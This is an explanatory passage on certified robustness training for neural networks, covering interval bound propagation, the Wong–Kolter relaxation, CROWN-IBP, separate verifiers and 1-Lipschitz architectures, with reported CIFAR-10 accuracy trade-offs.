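Tight relaxations have still not replaced intervals in practice. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls IBP the method of choice for computing training bounds and attributes this to its favourable optimisation properties. It also cites work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, so there is still reason to make such training easier to optimise. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent state-of-the-art methods are built around IBP. No leading method therefore trains on the Wong–Kolter bound alone, and its nearest relative in training is CROWN-IBP's backward pass.

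Recent methods have also moved away from the original interval loss. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* describes how they deliberately use unsound interval bounds during training to regularise the network less. For instance, a training box smaller than the adversary's gives narrower intervals but no guarantee for the full box. Other methods mix the interval loss with adversarial training. The final certificate is still valid because, as with Wong and colleagues' random projections, it comes from a separate computation on the finished network, now usually branch and bound.

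Wong and Kolter needed one bound that could both guide training and prove the result. Modern methods can train on whatever produces a good network, then use a separate verifier such as α,β-CROWN for the proof.

Another approach avoids relaxations by restricting the architecture. In a 1-Lipschitz network, changing every input coordinate by at most ε changes each score by at most ε, so the prediction cannot change if the top score leads every other score by more than 2ε. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* names SortNet as the best of these models.

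Rankings by certified error alone can mislead, because interval-based methods let the user trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. In 2019, adjusting κ lowered CROWN-IBP's clean error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 54.02% to 45.47% but raised its certified error from 66.94% to 69.55%. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) introduces multi-objective hyperparameter optimisation to search for a range of good trade-offs instead of a single best setting.
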